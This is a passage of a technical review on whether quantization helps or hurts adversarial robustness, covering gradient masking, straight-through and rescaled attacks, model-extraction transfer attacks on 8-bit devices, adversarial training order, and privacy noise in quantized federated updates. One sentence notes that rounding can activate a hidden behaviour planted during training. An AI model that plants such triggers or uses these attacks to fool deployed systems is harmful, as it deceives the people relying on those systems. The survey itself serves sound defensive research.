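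Rounding can erase an attacker's small changes, and this is easiest to study in a classifier that rounds only its inputs. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers that compare each input with fixed thresholds and look up the resulting bits in memory tables. For example, suppose the inputs are 0.34 and 0.74, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an attacker can shift each input by up to γ. At γ = 0.07, the first input can cross 0.4 and the second 0.8, so the attacker can change at most two bits. At γ = 0.05, neither input can reach a threshold, which proves that no attack of that size can change the answer. With nine evenly spaced thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, both inputs could cross one even at γ = 0.05.

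The experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. On handwritten digits, Coutinho and colleagues found that finer thresholds could make attacks much more successful while barely changing clean accuracy. However, coarse thresholds did not protect the classifier in every setting. When the same kind of classifier screened network traffic for intrusions, altered inputs led it to classify many network attacks as normal.

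### Low-precision activations and Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues rounded the activations of a large network, a Wide ResNet, to between 1 and 5 bits. They attacked it with FGSM at γ = 8/255, using the straight-through estimator to approximate gradients through the rounding. The table also includes networks trained with their remedy, Defensive Quantization.

| Activations | Conventional: clean | Conventional: robust | Defensive: clean | Defensive: robust |
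|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

At 5 bits, conventional quantization barely reduced clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy by 9 points. On VGG-16, the drop at 5 bits was 25 points.

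Defensive Quantization limits the factor by which each layer can enlarge a change, its Lipschitz constant. These factors multiply from layer to layer, as the ten factors of 1.2 did above. The method adds this penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every matrix preserves the lengths of vectors, so a small change to the input stays small however many layers it passes through.

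Most of the benefit comes from the penalty. The penalty alone raised the full-precision network's robust accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%, and rounding added at most another 2.7 points. The reversal is still notable, since conventional rounding had lowered robust accuracy by at least 9 points.

However, these results depend on a weak attack. When Lin and colleagues used ten steps of PGD at the same γ, the ordinary full-precision network scored 1%, and a 1-bit network with Defensive Quantization scored 4%. At γ = 2/255 the scores were 56% and 62%. Rounding the image itself did no better at the larger γ, with a score of 2% after reducing the colours to 5 bits and smoothing the image slightly.

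Results against transfer attacks were mixed. Against PGD examples built on a separate VGG-16 at γ = 8/255, the defended network scored 50% and the ordinary one 64%. This contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently improves robustness to such attacks. On photographs of house numbers, the defended network scored two points higher than the ordinary one.

The weak attack also makes the original finding harder to interpret. The full-precision network scored 39.3% mostly because FGSM failed, so part of the drop at 5 bits may only reflect FGSM working better on the rounded network. But conventionally rounded networks also did worse against FGSM examples from the separate VGG-16, so some of the loss of robustness is probably real.

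### Weights, activations and 1-bit networks

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated the effect of rounding weights from that of rounding activations. They trained 1- to 4-bit networks with the rounding in place, leaving the input and final layers unrounded, and attacked each network directly. The attacks included BIM, a many-step attack similar to PGD, and SPSA and ZOO, which estimate gradients from the network's outputs. The first three attacks in the table limited the perturbation size to γ = 0.03, about 8/255, while ZOO and Carlini-Wagner had no fixed limit.

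| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | SPSA | ZOO | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 2-bit weights | 88% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 1-bit weights | 88% | 11% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 73% | 5% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 83% | 6% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 66% | 66% | 16% | 56% | 11% |

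Rounding only the weights had almost no effect. Rounding the activations as well appeared to defeat ZOO, but BIM and SPSA still fooled the 2-bit and 4-bit networks on nearly every image. Only the fully 1-bit network withstood BIM, but it lost ten points of clean accuracy, and SPSA cut its robust accuracy from 66% to 16%. SPSA's success where BIM failed suggests gradient masking.

Because robust accuracy is so close to zero, the size of the successful changes is more informative. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes with an average overall length of 0.58 for the full-precision network and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the fully rounded networks of 2 to 4 bits, so by this measure the rounded networks were neither easier nor harder to fool. The fully 1-bit network needed changes of 0.78, an apparent gain in robustness of about a third.

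### Why ordinary attacks fail on rounded networks

A rounded activation is a staircase function, so its exact gradient is useless to the attacker. Estimating the slope from two nearby points can be just as misleading. With 4-bit steps of 0.067 and test points 0.002 apart, the estimate is 0 if both points lie on the same step and about 33 if an edge falls between them, while the staircase's average slope is 1. ZOO makes this kind of estimate one pixel at a time, which explains why it failed once the activations were rounded.

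The Carlini-Wagner attack avoided the problem by using the straight-through estimator. SPSA changes all the pixels at random and averages many estimates, which smooths out the steps. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO finds better gradients when it succeeds, because the changes that fooled the 2-bit network were much smaller, at 0.13 against 0.60. But ZOO lowered that network's accuracy only from about 87% to 83%, so it may have succeeded only on the images closest to the decision boundary.

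Very high confidence can also make gradients vanish, even without the staircase. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) found that 1-bit networks often produce such large class scores that their confidence is effectively 100%. The usual loss gives a gradient proportional to the gap between the confidence and 100%. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 50 higher, that gap is about 2 × 10⁻²². 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero.

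To fix this, Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the scores by a constant during the attack. Multiplying by 0.1 reduces the lead to 5 and widens the gap to about 0.7%, which is enough for a usable gradient. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers do not change. Too small a constant would shrink the gradients again, so they offer two ways to choose it. The next table compares the rescaled attack with ordinary 20-step PGD at γ = 8/255.

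| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 93.2% | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 91.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.0% |

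The fully 1-bit VGG-16 appeared to withstand PGD on 78% of images, and on 59% when the attack tried 20 random starting points. Rescaling reduced this to almost zero. The standard warning signs of gradient masking were only partly useful. Two appeared, since extra attack steps did not help and transfer attacks from a full-precision network beat white-box attacks. A third did not, since a larger γ raised the success rate.

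An attack without gradients is not always a sufficient check of robustness either. The fully 1-bit ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 21.5% under the Square Attack, a random search guided by the network's scores, but only 0.03% under the gradient-based rescaled PGD.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that 1-bit weights alone cause no masking. This is probably because Bernhard and colleagues left the final layer in full precision, which can keep the class scores in a normal range, while Gupta and Ajanthan quantized every layer in the networks above. Their ImageNet networks had full-precision first and last layers and extra scaling factors, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely against them.

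### Transfer between precisions

An attacker may have the original model but not the rounded version that runs on a device. Bernhard and colleagues used BIM to build adversarial examples on their full-precision CIFAR-10 network, which classified 7% of them correctly. Networks with rounded weights scored 27% to 33% on the same examples, and those with 2 to 4 bits for both weights and activations scored 26% to 38%. The fully 1-bit network scored 64%. Examples built on the fully 1-bit network hardly affected the full-precision one, which still scored 88%.

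Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks transfer poorly between full-precision and quantized networks. Rounding may send the original and altered values to the same level, which they call quantization shift. The gradients of the two networks may also point in different directions, and they found them nearly perpendicular. However, they trained each network separately. Two full-precision networks trained separately also differ, and the study does not measure transfer between them. Some of the protection may therefore come from different weights rather than fewer bits.

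A stronger attack also transferred better. On house numbers, the fully rounded networks of 2 to 4 bits were 53% to 55% accurate on BIM examples and 23% to 27% accurate on Carlini-Wagner examples, which could make larger changes to individual pixels.

Bernhard and colleagues tried to use weak transfer as a defence by combining five networks of different precisions into an ensemble that accepted a prediction only when enough networks agreed. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble rejected or correctly classified 60% of Carlini-Wagner examples built on the full-precision network, but only 44% of BIM examples. It also rejected 13% of clean images. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

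### 8-bit models on microcontrollers

The networks above used fewer bits than most deployed models. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested 8-bit and 16-bit post-training quantization of small image classifiers for microcontrollers. The 8-bit models generally appeared the most robust and the full-precision models the least. Costa and Pinto concluded that quantization moves images further from the decision boundary.

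They did not attack the rounded models with white-box methods. The software they targeted uses a different number of fractional bits for different values, even within one layer, so they considered exact gradients impossible to compute. If they had converted everything back to floating point, they would have been attacking the full-precision model, and using the result on the rounded one would be a transfer attack. Quantization-aware training simulates integer arithmetic in floating point, so approximate gradients may be possible, but neither microcontroller study tried them.

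In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) sent 50,000 images to the device, recorded only the predicted labels, and trained full-precision copies to imitate its model. The copies agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of images. They then built FGSM and PGD examples on a copy at γ = 8/255 and tested them on the original. The table compares these results with Costa and Pinto's for the same type of network.

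| Study | Attack | 8-bit accuracy | Full-precision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Pinto | None | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| | ZOO | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| | Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| | Square Attack, limit on overall length | 67.8% | 47.3% |
| | Boundary attack | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| | GeoDA | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | None | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| | FGSM built on a copy | 50.0% | 51.1% |
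| | PGD built on a copy | 38.0% | 40.2% |

The 8-bit model's large advantage appears only under ZOO and the Square Attack, which rely on small differences in confidence scores that rounding can hide. The boundary attack and GeoDA use only the predicted label, and they fooled both versions about equally often. They needed larger changes for the 8-bit model, with a reported maximum of 0.08 per pixel, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the other version. But PGD examples from a copy, limited to changes of 0.03 per pixel, fooled the 8-bit model on more than half the images it had classified correctly, so 0.08 probably overstates the change an attacker needs.

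Huckelberry and colleagues' attack worked almost equally well on the 8-bit and full-precision models. They describe it as specific to quantized hardware because it beat the score-based attacks only on the 8-bit model, but that difference arose because the rival attacks failed there. Results were similar for a second task, detecting whether a person is in the picture. The 8-bit model scored 73.4% under FGSM and 75.7% under PGD, and the full-precision model scored 75.5% and 74.4%. This similarity is expected from the arithmetic of rounding, since a change of 8/255 spans eight steps of an 8-bit image.

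The attack is also practical. Querying the device took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller, and the attacker has to do it only once.

### Language models and other attacks

Tests on language models provide weaker evidence, because they rarely use an attacker who adapts to the model. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared original and quantized models that write code in *Smaller = Weaker?*. They changed the prompts by capitalizing random letters, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The quantized model held up better in 51.59% of tests and the original in 42.86%. These percentages would fit 65 and 54 wins in 126 comparisons, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

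The study's score also favours models that were less accurate originally, because it compares how many percentage points each model loses. If the original model's accuracy falls from 50% to 43% and the quantized model's from 40% to 34%, the quantized model counts as more robust, although it has lost a larger share of its correct answers. Since the prompt changes were not optimized against either model, the study measures tolerance of rewording more than resistance to attack.

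Rounding helps less against attacks that make large changes. A patch attack, for example, replaces a small part of an image and may change those pixels by any amount. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests a training defence against such patches on networks from 32 bits down to 2. Rounding can even activate hidden behaviour that someone planted during training. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tries to remove this behaviour.

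### Which gains remain?

The next table groups the image results by what the networks rounded. "Adapted" means the attacker used the straight-through estimator, rescaled the scores, or otherwise accounted for the rounding.

| Rounded values | Bits | Adapted white-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1 to 4 | No meaningful gain | Weaker than a direct attack |
| Activations only | 1 to 5 | Loss under FGSM | Loss under FGSM |
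| Weights and activations | 1 | Gain disappears | Much weaker than a direct attack |
| Weights and activations | 2 to 4 | No meaningful gain | Weaker than a direct attack |
| Weights and activations | 8 | Not tested | No meaningful gain |

Quantization still improves robustness only against an attacker who has a different version of the model, and the gain is largest for fully 1-bit networks. This offers little protection on real devices because companies often ship the same model to every user inside an app, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your Boundaries*. Anyone who extracts the model from one device has white-box access to the copies on all the others. In one of the paper's tests, FGSM examples built on one copy worked every time on the others.

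One proposed defence gives each device slightly different weights. At a moderate setting, it stopped 58.3% of attacks from spreading between devices, and 55.3% after 16-bit quantization. The protection therefore came from the differences between the copies, and quantization slightly reduced it. A hostile client in a federation also has the global model, so it can quantize its copy in the same way as the deployed version and attack that copy directly.

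## Does the robustness gained by adversarial training survive quantization?

Rounding an adversarially trained network to 8 bits usually barely reduces its robust accuracy, and in the most detailed comparison a 4-bit version was just as robust. Below 4 bits, the result depends on the network and on how well the rounding grid fits its weights. The order of the steps matters less than the kind of training that comes last. A network that finishes its training on unaltered images loses its robustness, with or without rounding.

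### A collapse at 3 bits

The main evidence of a conflict comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (Song, Fallon and Li, 2020). Song, Fallon and Li rounded the weights of trained networks to 3 bits on an evenly spaced grid and left the activations in full precision. They used three versions each of a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and a wide ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. One version used feedback learning, which adds training examples to widen the gap between the images and the decision boundary. The attack in the table is white-box PGD.

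| Dataset and training | Clean: full precision | Clean: 3 bits | Robust: full precision | Robust: 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, feedback learning | 99.2% | 99.0% | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.4% | 42.7% | 97.8% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, feedback learning | 93.8% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
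| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |

The adversarially trained networks lost far more accuracy than the others, but most of the loss came from rounding rather than from the attack. After rounding, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 19.8% of unaltered images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The attack lowered its accuracy by just two more percentage points. Rounding also halved the clean accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so this grid was too coarse for that architecture even without adversarial training.

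To explain the result, Song, Fallon and Li split the error in a layer's output into parts. If W is the layer's weight matrix, ΔW the change from rounding, x the input and Δx the attacker's change, the output moves by

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The first term is the effect of the attack, the second is the effect of rounding, and the third is small enough to ignore. The first two both reduce the same safety margin. If the correct class leads by 1.0, an attack that removes 0.7 and a rounding error that removes 0.4 change the prediction only when combined. Rounding can therefore lower robust accuracy even when clean accuracy does not fall.

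They measured the rounding term by the Lipschitz constant of ΔW, which is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input. This constant depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size. If all four entries of a 2-by-2 error matrix are 0.1, the constant is 0.2. Changing the sign of one entry reduces it to about 0.14, because the errors then partly cancel.

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had the largest constants of the three. On CIFAR-10, its constant was above 2 in the last layer, but the feedback-learning network, which withstood rounding best, had larger constants in the earlier layers. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the last layer. The constant is also hard to interpret there, because rescaling the whole layer would change it without changing the predictions. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant of W would remove this problem.

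The paper's own remedy does not resolve the conflict either. It combines feedback learning with a nonlinear stretching of the last layers' weights, which Song, Fallon and Li present as a form of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, the stretching raised the rounded network's accuracy under PGD from 5.9% to 86.9%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still reduced accuracy to 23.1%.

### Choosing bits layer by layer

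A year later, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, showed that a better choice of grid prevents most of the collapse. Their algorithm starts from a finished, adversarially trained network and works through it one layer at a time:

1. Round the layer's weights to 1 bit.
2. Compute the Lipschitz constants of the rounded weights and of the rounding error.
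3. Add a bit and repeat until both constants are below their limits.
4. Do this once with an evenly spaced (linear) grid and once with a logarithmic one, and keep the version with the smaller error constant.

The rounded weights' constant may be at most 10% above the original's. The error's constant may be at most 0.3 if the original is below 3, and at most 1.5 otherwise. For example, a layer with an original constant of 2 needs enough bits to keep the first constant at or below 2.2 and the second at or below 0.3. Neither measure uses any images, so the search requires no attacks.

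A logarithmic grid has levels closer together near zero, so it is more precise than a linear grid for small weights and less precise for large ones. With eight levels between −1 and 1, a linear grid has positive levels at about 0.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1, while a logarithmic grid might have them at 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A weight of 0.3 then becomes 0.43 on the linear grid and 0.25 on the logarithmic grid. A weight of 0.8 becomes 0.71 on the linear grid and 1 on the logarithmic grid.

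| Rounding | MNIST: clean | MNIST: white-box PGD | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: white-box PGD | CIFAR-10: transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 94.4% | 87.3% | 46.8% | 80.6% |
| 3 bits, linear | 42.7% | 40.2% | 19.8% | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic | 93.5% | 81.6% | 33.9% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Chosen by layer | 94.3% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 48.6% | 75.7% |

The full-precision CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is 46.8% here and 66.8% in the 2020 paper, although its clean accuracy is the same in both. The attack settings probably changed, so the two robust accuracies are not comparable.

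The recovery on CIFAR-10 came despite a lower average number of bits. The algorithm chose logarithmic grids for every layer, with 4 bits for the first two layers and the last, 2 bits for nine layers in between, and 3 bits for the rest. That averages 2.8 bits per layer, fewer than in the uniform version that scored 33.9% on clean images. In the layers where the two versions differ, the mean error constant was 0.26 for both, but its standard deviation fell from 0.39 to 0.13. This is consistent with a few badly rounded layers having caused most of the damage.

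The paper's conclusion that careful settings restore full-precision robustness holds for white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under transferred attacks fell by about five points, as did clean accuracy, and MNIST lost 12 points under white-box PGD. The measure is a useful rule of thumb rather than a guarantee, because the limits of 0.3 and 1.5 came from trial and error on these networks, and another network may need different ones. The accompanying derivation also assumes that an activation function's output is proportional to its input, which is not true of common functions such as ReLU.

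### Passing gradients through the rounding

Both of these methods round a network after training. Adversarial quantization-aware training lets the network adapt to rounding and attacks together. It solves the same two nested problems as ordinary adversarial training, but computes the loss with rounded weights and, usually, rounded activations. Both problems require gradients through the rounding step, taken with respect to the pixels for the attack and the stored full-precision weights for the training step.

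Lin and colleagues give the straight-through estimator in a form that a program can use directly:

y = x + stop_gradient[Q(x) − x]

In the forward pass, the two x terms cancel and y equals Q(x), the rounded value. In the backward pass, the program treats the bracket as a constant, so the slope of y with respect to x is 1. On a 4-bit grid from 0 to 1, the forward pass rounds 0.31 to 0.333, and the backward pass leaves the gradient unchanged.

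If the attack's gradients are poor, the network trains on weak adversarial examples and ends up only appearing robust. Lin and colleagues reproduced such a case by adversarially training three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in full precision and two with 2-bit quantization. One of the 2-bit networks passed its activations through tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and so shrinks their gradients. It scored 71.0% under white-box PGD but only 61.6% under transferred PGD, the reverse of what a reliable evaluation should show. The other 2-bit network used ReLU6, which limits values to between 0 and 6, and scored 48.9% and 59.4% on the same two attacks. The full-precision network scored 50.5% and 65.6%.

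Quantizing attention, the step in which a transformer weighs parts of its input against each other, can also make training unstable. Zhang, Noto and colleagues (2026), in *Attn-QAT*, found this when they combined 4-bit attention in the forward pass with an ordinary high-precision backward pass. Common software recomputes the attention scores during the backward pass, and making that recomputation match the 4-bit forward pass was one of the two changes that stabilized training.

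### Which order works best?

A developer can combine adversarial training with quantization in three basic ways: train adversarially and then round the network, train adversarially with simulated rounding, or round an ordinary network and then fine-tune it adversarially. The last two overlap because both send gradients through the rounding. They differ mainly in where training starts and how long it lasts.

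Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. They rounded both the weights and the activations of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and tested it with PGD at 8/255. For post-training quantization, they used a grid with finer steps where values are most common. Their adversarially trained network in full precision was 77.1% accurate on clean images and 46.4% accurate under attack.

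| Starting network | Next step | 8 bits: clean | 8 bits: robust | 4 bits: clean | 4 bits: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Rounding only | 77.0% | 46.6% | 76.2% | 47.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarial training with simulated rounding | 77.4% | 47.4% | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| Random weights | Adversarial training with simulated rounding | 74.4% | 46.8% | 72.2% | 45.8% |
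| Ordinarily trained | Adversarial training with simulated rounding | 67.2% | 36.9% | 65.0% | 50.3% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary training with simulated rounding | 90.5% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 0.1% |

Rounding alone preserved the robustness at both precisions. The paper's text describes a decline in robustness as the number of bits falls, but its figures show a slight rise. A gain of one or two points under PGD alone is weak evidence of greater robustness, because rounded activations can hinder the attack. Further adversarial training after the first round added at most another point, so rounding alone did nearly as well as the recipe that needed the most computation. It is also the easiest to use in a federation, since the server can round the finished model without changing how the clients train.

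The one serious mistake, shown in the last row of the table, was to train the rounded network for sixty passes over unaltered images. This raised clean accuracy by more than ten points but eliminated the robustness. The same training in full precision also left a robust accuracy of 0%, so rounding did not cause the loss. Developers often fine-tune a rounded network to recover lost accuracy, which here would remove the robustness gained by adversarial training.

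The studies disagree about starting from an ordinarily trained network. In the ResNet-20 experiment, starting this way gave the lowest clean accuracy at every precision and, at 8 bits, about ten points less robust accuracy than the other adversarial recipes. About half of that gap was already present at full precision, where robust accuracy was 41.3%. The 50.3% robust accuracy at 4 bits doesn't fit the results at 6 and 8 bits and needs checking with a stronger attack.

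Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, got much better results from the same starting point. They rounded an ordinary ResNet-18 to 8 bits and fine-tuned it adversarially for three passes over CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 60.0%, compared with 57.2% for a full-precision network trained adversarially from scratch. But on Fashion-MNIST, a small network reached only 79.4% this way, compared with 82.5% when trained adversarially from scratch. A ResNet-18 is also about forty times the size of a ResNet-20, which may make it easier to adapt.

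The advantage on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect a weak baseline. The network trained from scratch had only 20 passes over the data and, unlike the fine-tuned one, did not use momentum, a standard technique for speeding up training. The saving in time is clearer, since full adversarial training took about 118 minutes and fine-tuning the rounded network took about 10.

Li, Meng and colleagues also trained the quantized network to imitate a robust full-precision one, which avoids generating new adversarial examples. Starting from the robust network's weights, the quantized network reached a robust accuracy of 48.2% at 8 bits and 45.1% at 4 bits. Starting from random weights, it reached only about 35% at either precision. Training on just 1% of the data still gave 45.7% at 8 bits, which could help a server that holds only a small dataset.

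### At 8 bits

Robustness survives 8-bit rounding, at least in convolutional networks, if survival means losing no more than two or three percentage points. Besides the ResNet-20 result, Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that rounding alone left an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 58.1% and a small Fashion-MNIST network at 82.8%, compared with 82.5% for the latter before rounding.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran the adapted white-box test that the microcontroller studies lacked. They attacked networks that use electroencephalogram signals to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. The attacks were built through simulated 8-bit rounding, using 20 steps of PGD and five random starts. Accuracy under attack changed from 42.4% to 42.1% for one network and from 22.8% to 22.6% for the other. Attacks also transferred almost perfectly between precisions, which is evidence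 against gradient masking. On a real device, 95% to 98% of the predictions matched the simulation. The experiment shows that 8-bit rounding barely changes an attack, but the networks had no adversarial training, so it does not show that rounding preserves a defence.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, by contrast, reports lower accuracy under attack after quantization. An adversarially trained network scored 74.5% under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.03 (about 8/255), while versions with quantization-aware training and post-training quantization scored 68.6% and 62.9%. The table doesn't give the bit width. Clean accuracy also fell by 6 and 13 points, which accounts for the whole difference. The attack lowered each network's accuracy by less than four points, so it was probably too weak to measure robustness.

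There is little evidence from stronger attacks. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested larger networks with two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, a standard suite that also includes other kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, an 8-bit vision transformer that was rounded and then fine-tuned scored 16.7%, compared with 13.8% for an adversarially trained one in full precision. The corresponding scores for a wide ResNet were 20.8% and 20.0%. Because the full-precision networks had so little robustness to lose, these comparisons are weak evidence about how quantization would affect a well-defended model.

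### At 4 bits or fewer

Robustness can survive 4-bit quantization, but less reliably. The ResNet-20 kept its robustness under PGD. Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that quantization-aware training also worked fairly well for a 4-bit ResNet-18 but failed completely for their small Fashion-MNIST network.

Transformers may be harder to round this far. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports that four vision transformers held up fairly well at 8 and 6 bits but lost between 12% and 17% of clean accuracy when everything was rounded to 4 bits. Rounding only the weights does less damage, but the loss can be larger on images unlike the clean test set. In *Recti-Q* (2026), transformers with 4-bit weights lost less than one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but one of them lost more than four on sketches of the same kinds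 of object. Neither result involves an attacker, so the robust accuracy of a well-defended 4-bit transformer is still unknown.

At 3 bits, the layer-wise method worked on CIFAR-10 with rounded weights and full-precision activations. Rounding the activations too was harder. In Li, Meng and colleagues' imitation experiment, a 3-bit ResNet-20 trained from random weights reached 29.9% robust accuracy, compared with 46.4% for the network it imitated. Training did not converge when it started from the robust weights.

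At 2 bits, none of the adversarial recipes in the table above produced a working ResNet-20, but Lin and colleagues' larger ResNet-18 with ReLU6 lost only 1.6 points under white-box PGD and 6.1 under transferred PGD. They also combined adversarial training with 1-bit activations and their penalty on error amplification. That network was 50% accurate under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 44% for adversarial training alone. They did not test the penalty without quantizing the activations in this setting, so the gain may come entirely from the penalty.

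## Do privacy noise and quantization help or hinder each other?

Quantization does not weaken a privacy guarantee if the rounding comes after the noise and uses no further private data. Coarse rounding can also reduce what a client's update reveals. Privacy noise and quantization conflict mainly over accuracy, because 4-bit arithmetic lowers a network's accuracy more during DP-SGD than during ordinary training. Rounding a finished model and rounding the clients' updates raise different privacy questions, although papers often treat them as one problem.

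### Rounding a finished private model

Rounding the weights of a model trained at ε = 3 preserves its privacy guarantee, because the rounding grid depends only on the weights.

Activations are different because their range depends on the inputs. If the developer runs the private training images through the network, the largest activation in some layer might be 6.2 without a certain image and 9.7 with it. The quantized model stores this maximum, so someone who knows the other images can tell from the value 9.7 that the image was in the data.

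Using public images avoids the problem, as in Usynin and colleagues' study, and so does choosing the range in advance. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026), for example, clips every client parameter to a public interval. Otherwise the developer has to use some of the privacy budget to set the range. Suppose the developer caps each image's largest activation at 10 and averages over 1,000 images. Replacing one image then moves the average by at most 0.01. Adding Laplace noise, an alternative to Gaussian noise that needs no δ, with a scale of 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 makes the average private at ε = 0.1. This noise is small compared with a range of about 6. But every layer needs its own range, and if the privacy losses are simply added, twenty layers would raise the total from ε = 3 to ε = 5.

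Other kinds of compression use private data more heavily. In *Differentially Private Model Compression*, Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues (2022) shrank the language model BERT at ε below 4.25. One method trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model's answers depend on the whole dataset, so it has to be trained privately too, and both training runs use up privacy budget. Another method removes the smallest weights during fine-tuning. Private data influence which weights are removed, so all the fine-tuning has to use DP-SGD. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 83.5%, while the half-size imitator scored 80.3%. The paper did not test quantization, but the same privacy accounting applies to quantization-aware training on private data.

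Quantization without privacy noise also reduces some leaks. *Bits for Privacy* (2025) tested three post-training quantization methods that use a small calibration set, and found that 2-bit models leaked about ten times less to membership inference than full-precision ones. The 2-bit models were also less accurate, and resistance to one attack does not guarantee privacy.

### Rounding the updates that clients send

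A client that wants both privacy and small updates should add noise first and round afterwards. Rounding first can enlarge the difference that the noise has to hide. On a grid with a spacing of 0.5, for example, 0.24 and 0.26 round to 0 and 0.5, so a difference of 0.02 becomes one of 0.5. Rounding after adding noise preserves the original privacy guarantee.

The exact guarantee is harder to calculate, because a rounded Gaussian is no longer Gaussian and the usual formulas don't describe it. Some earlier researchers treated rounding as an extra disturbance to the weights before the noise, and concluded that it harmed privacy. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Quantization in Federated Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion by working out the probability of each rounded output. In their scheme, each client does the following:

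1. It clips its update to length B/2, so that two possible updates differ by at most B.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry.
3. It rounds each entry at random to one of the two nearest of k levels between −B and B. An entry three-quarters of the way up to the next level goes up with probability 3/4, so the rounding is correct on average.

They measure privacy with Rényi differential privacy, which summarizes the ratio between each output's probability under one dataset and its probability under a neighbouring dataset. At order α = 1, it is the average logarithm of this ratio. As α grows, it approaches the largest value of that logarithm, which is the ε of standard differential privacy with δ = 0.

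A one-bit example shows why rounding helps. Let B = 1, let the noise have standard deviation 1, and let the update be a single number, 0.5 for one dataset and −0.5 for its neighbour. If the client can send only −1 or 1, it sends 1 with probability 66.6% for the first dataset and 33.4% for the second. The average log ratio is 0.23, compared with 0.5 for the unrounded Gaussian. The worst log ratio is ln(66.6 / 33.4) = 0.69, so this bit has ε = 0.69 with δ = 0. The unrounded Gaussian has no finite ε at δ = 0, because an extreme output can be arbitrarily strong evidence for one of the datasets.

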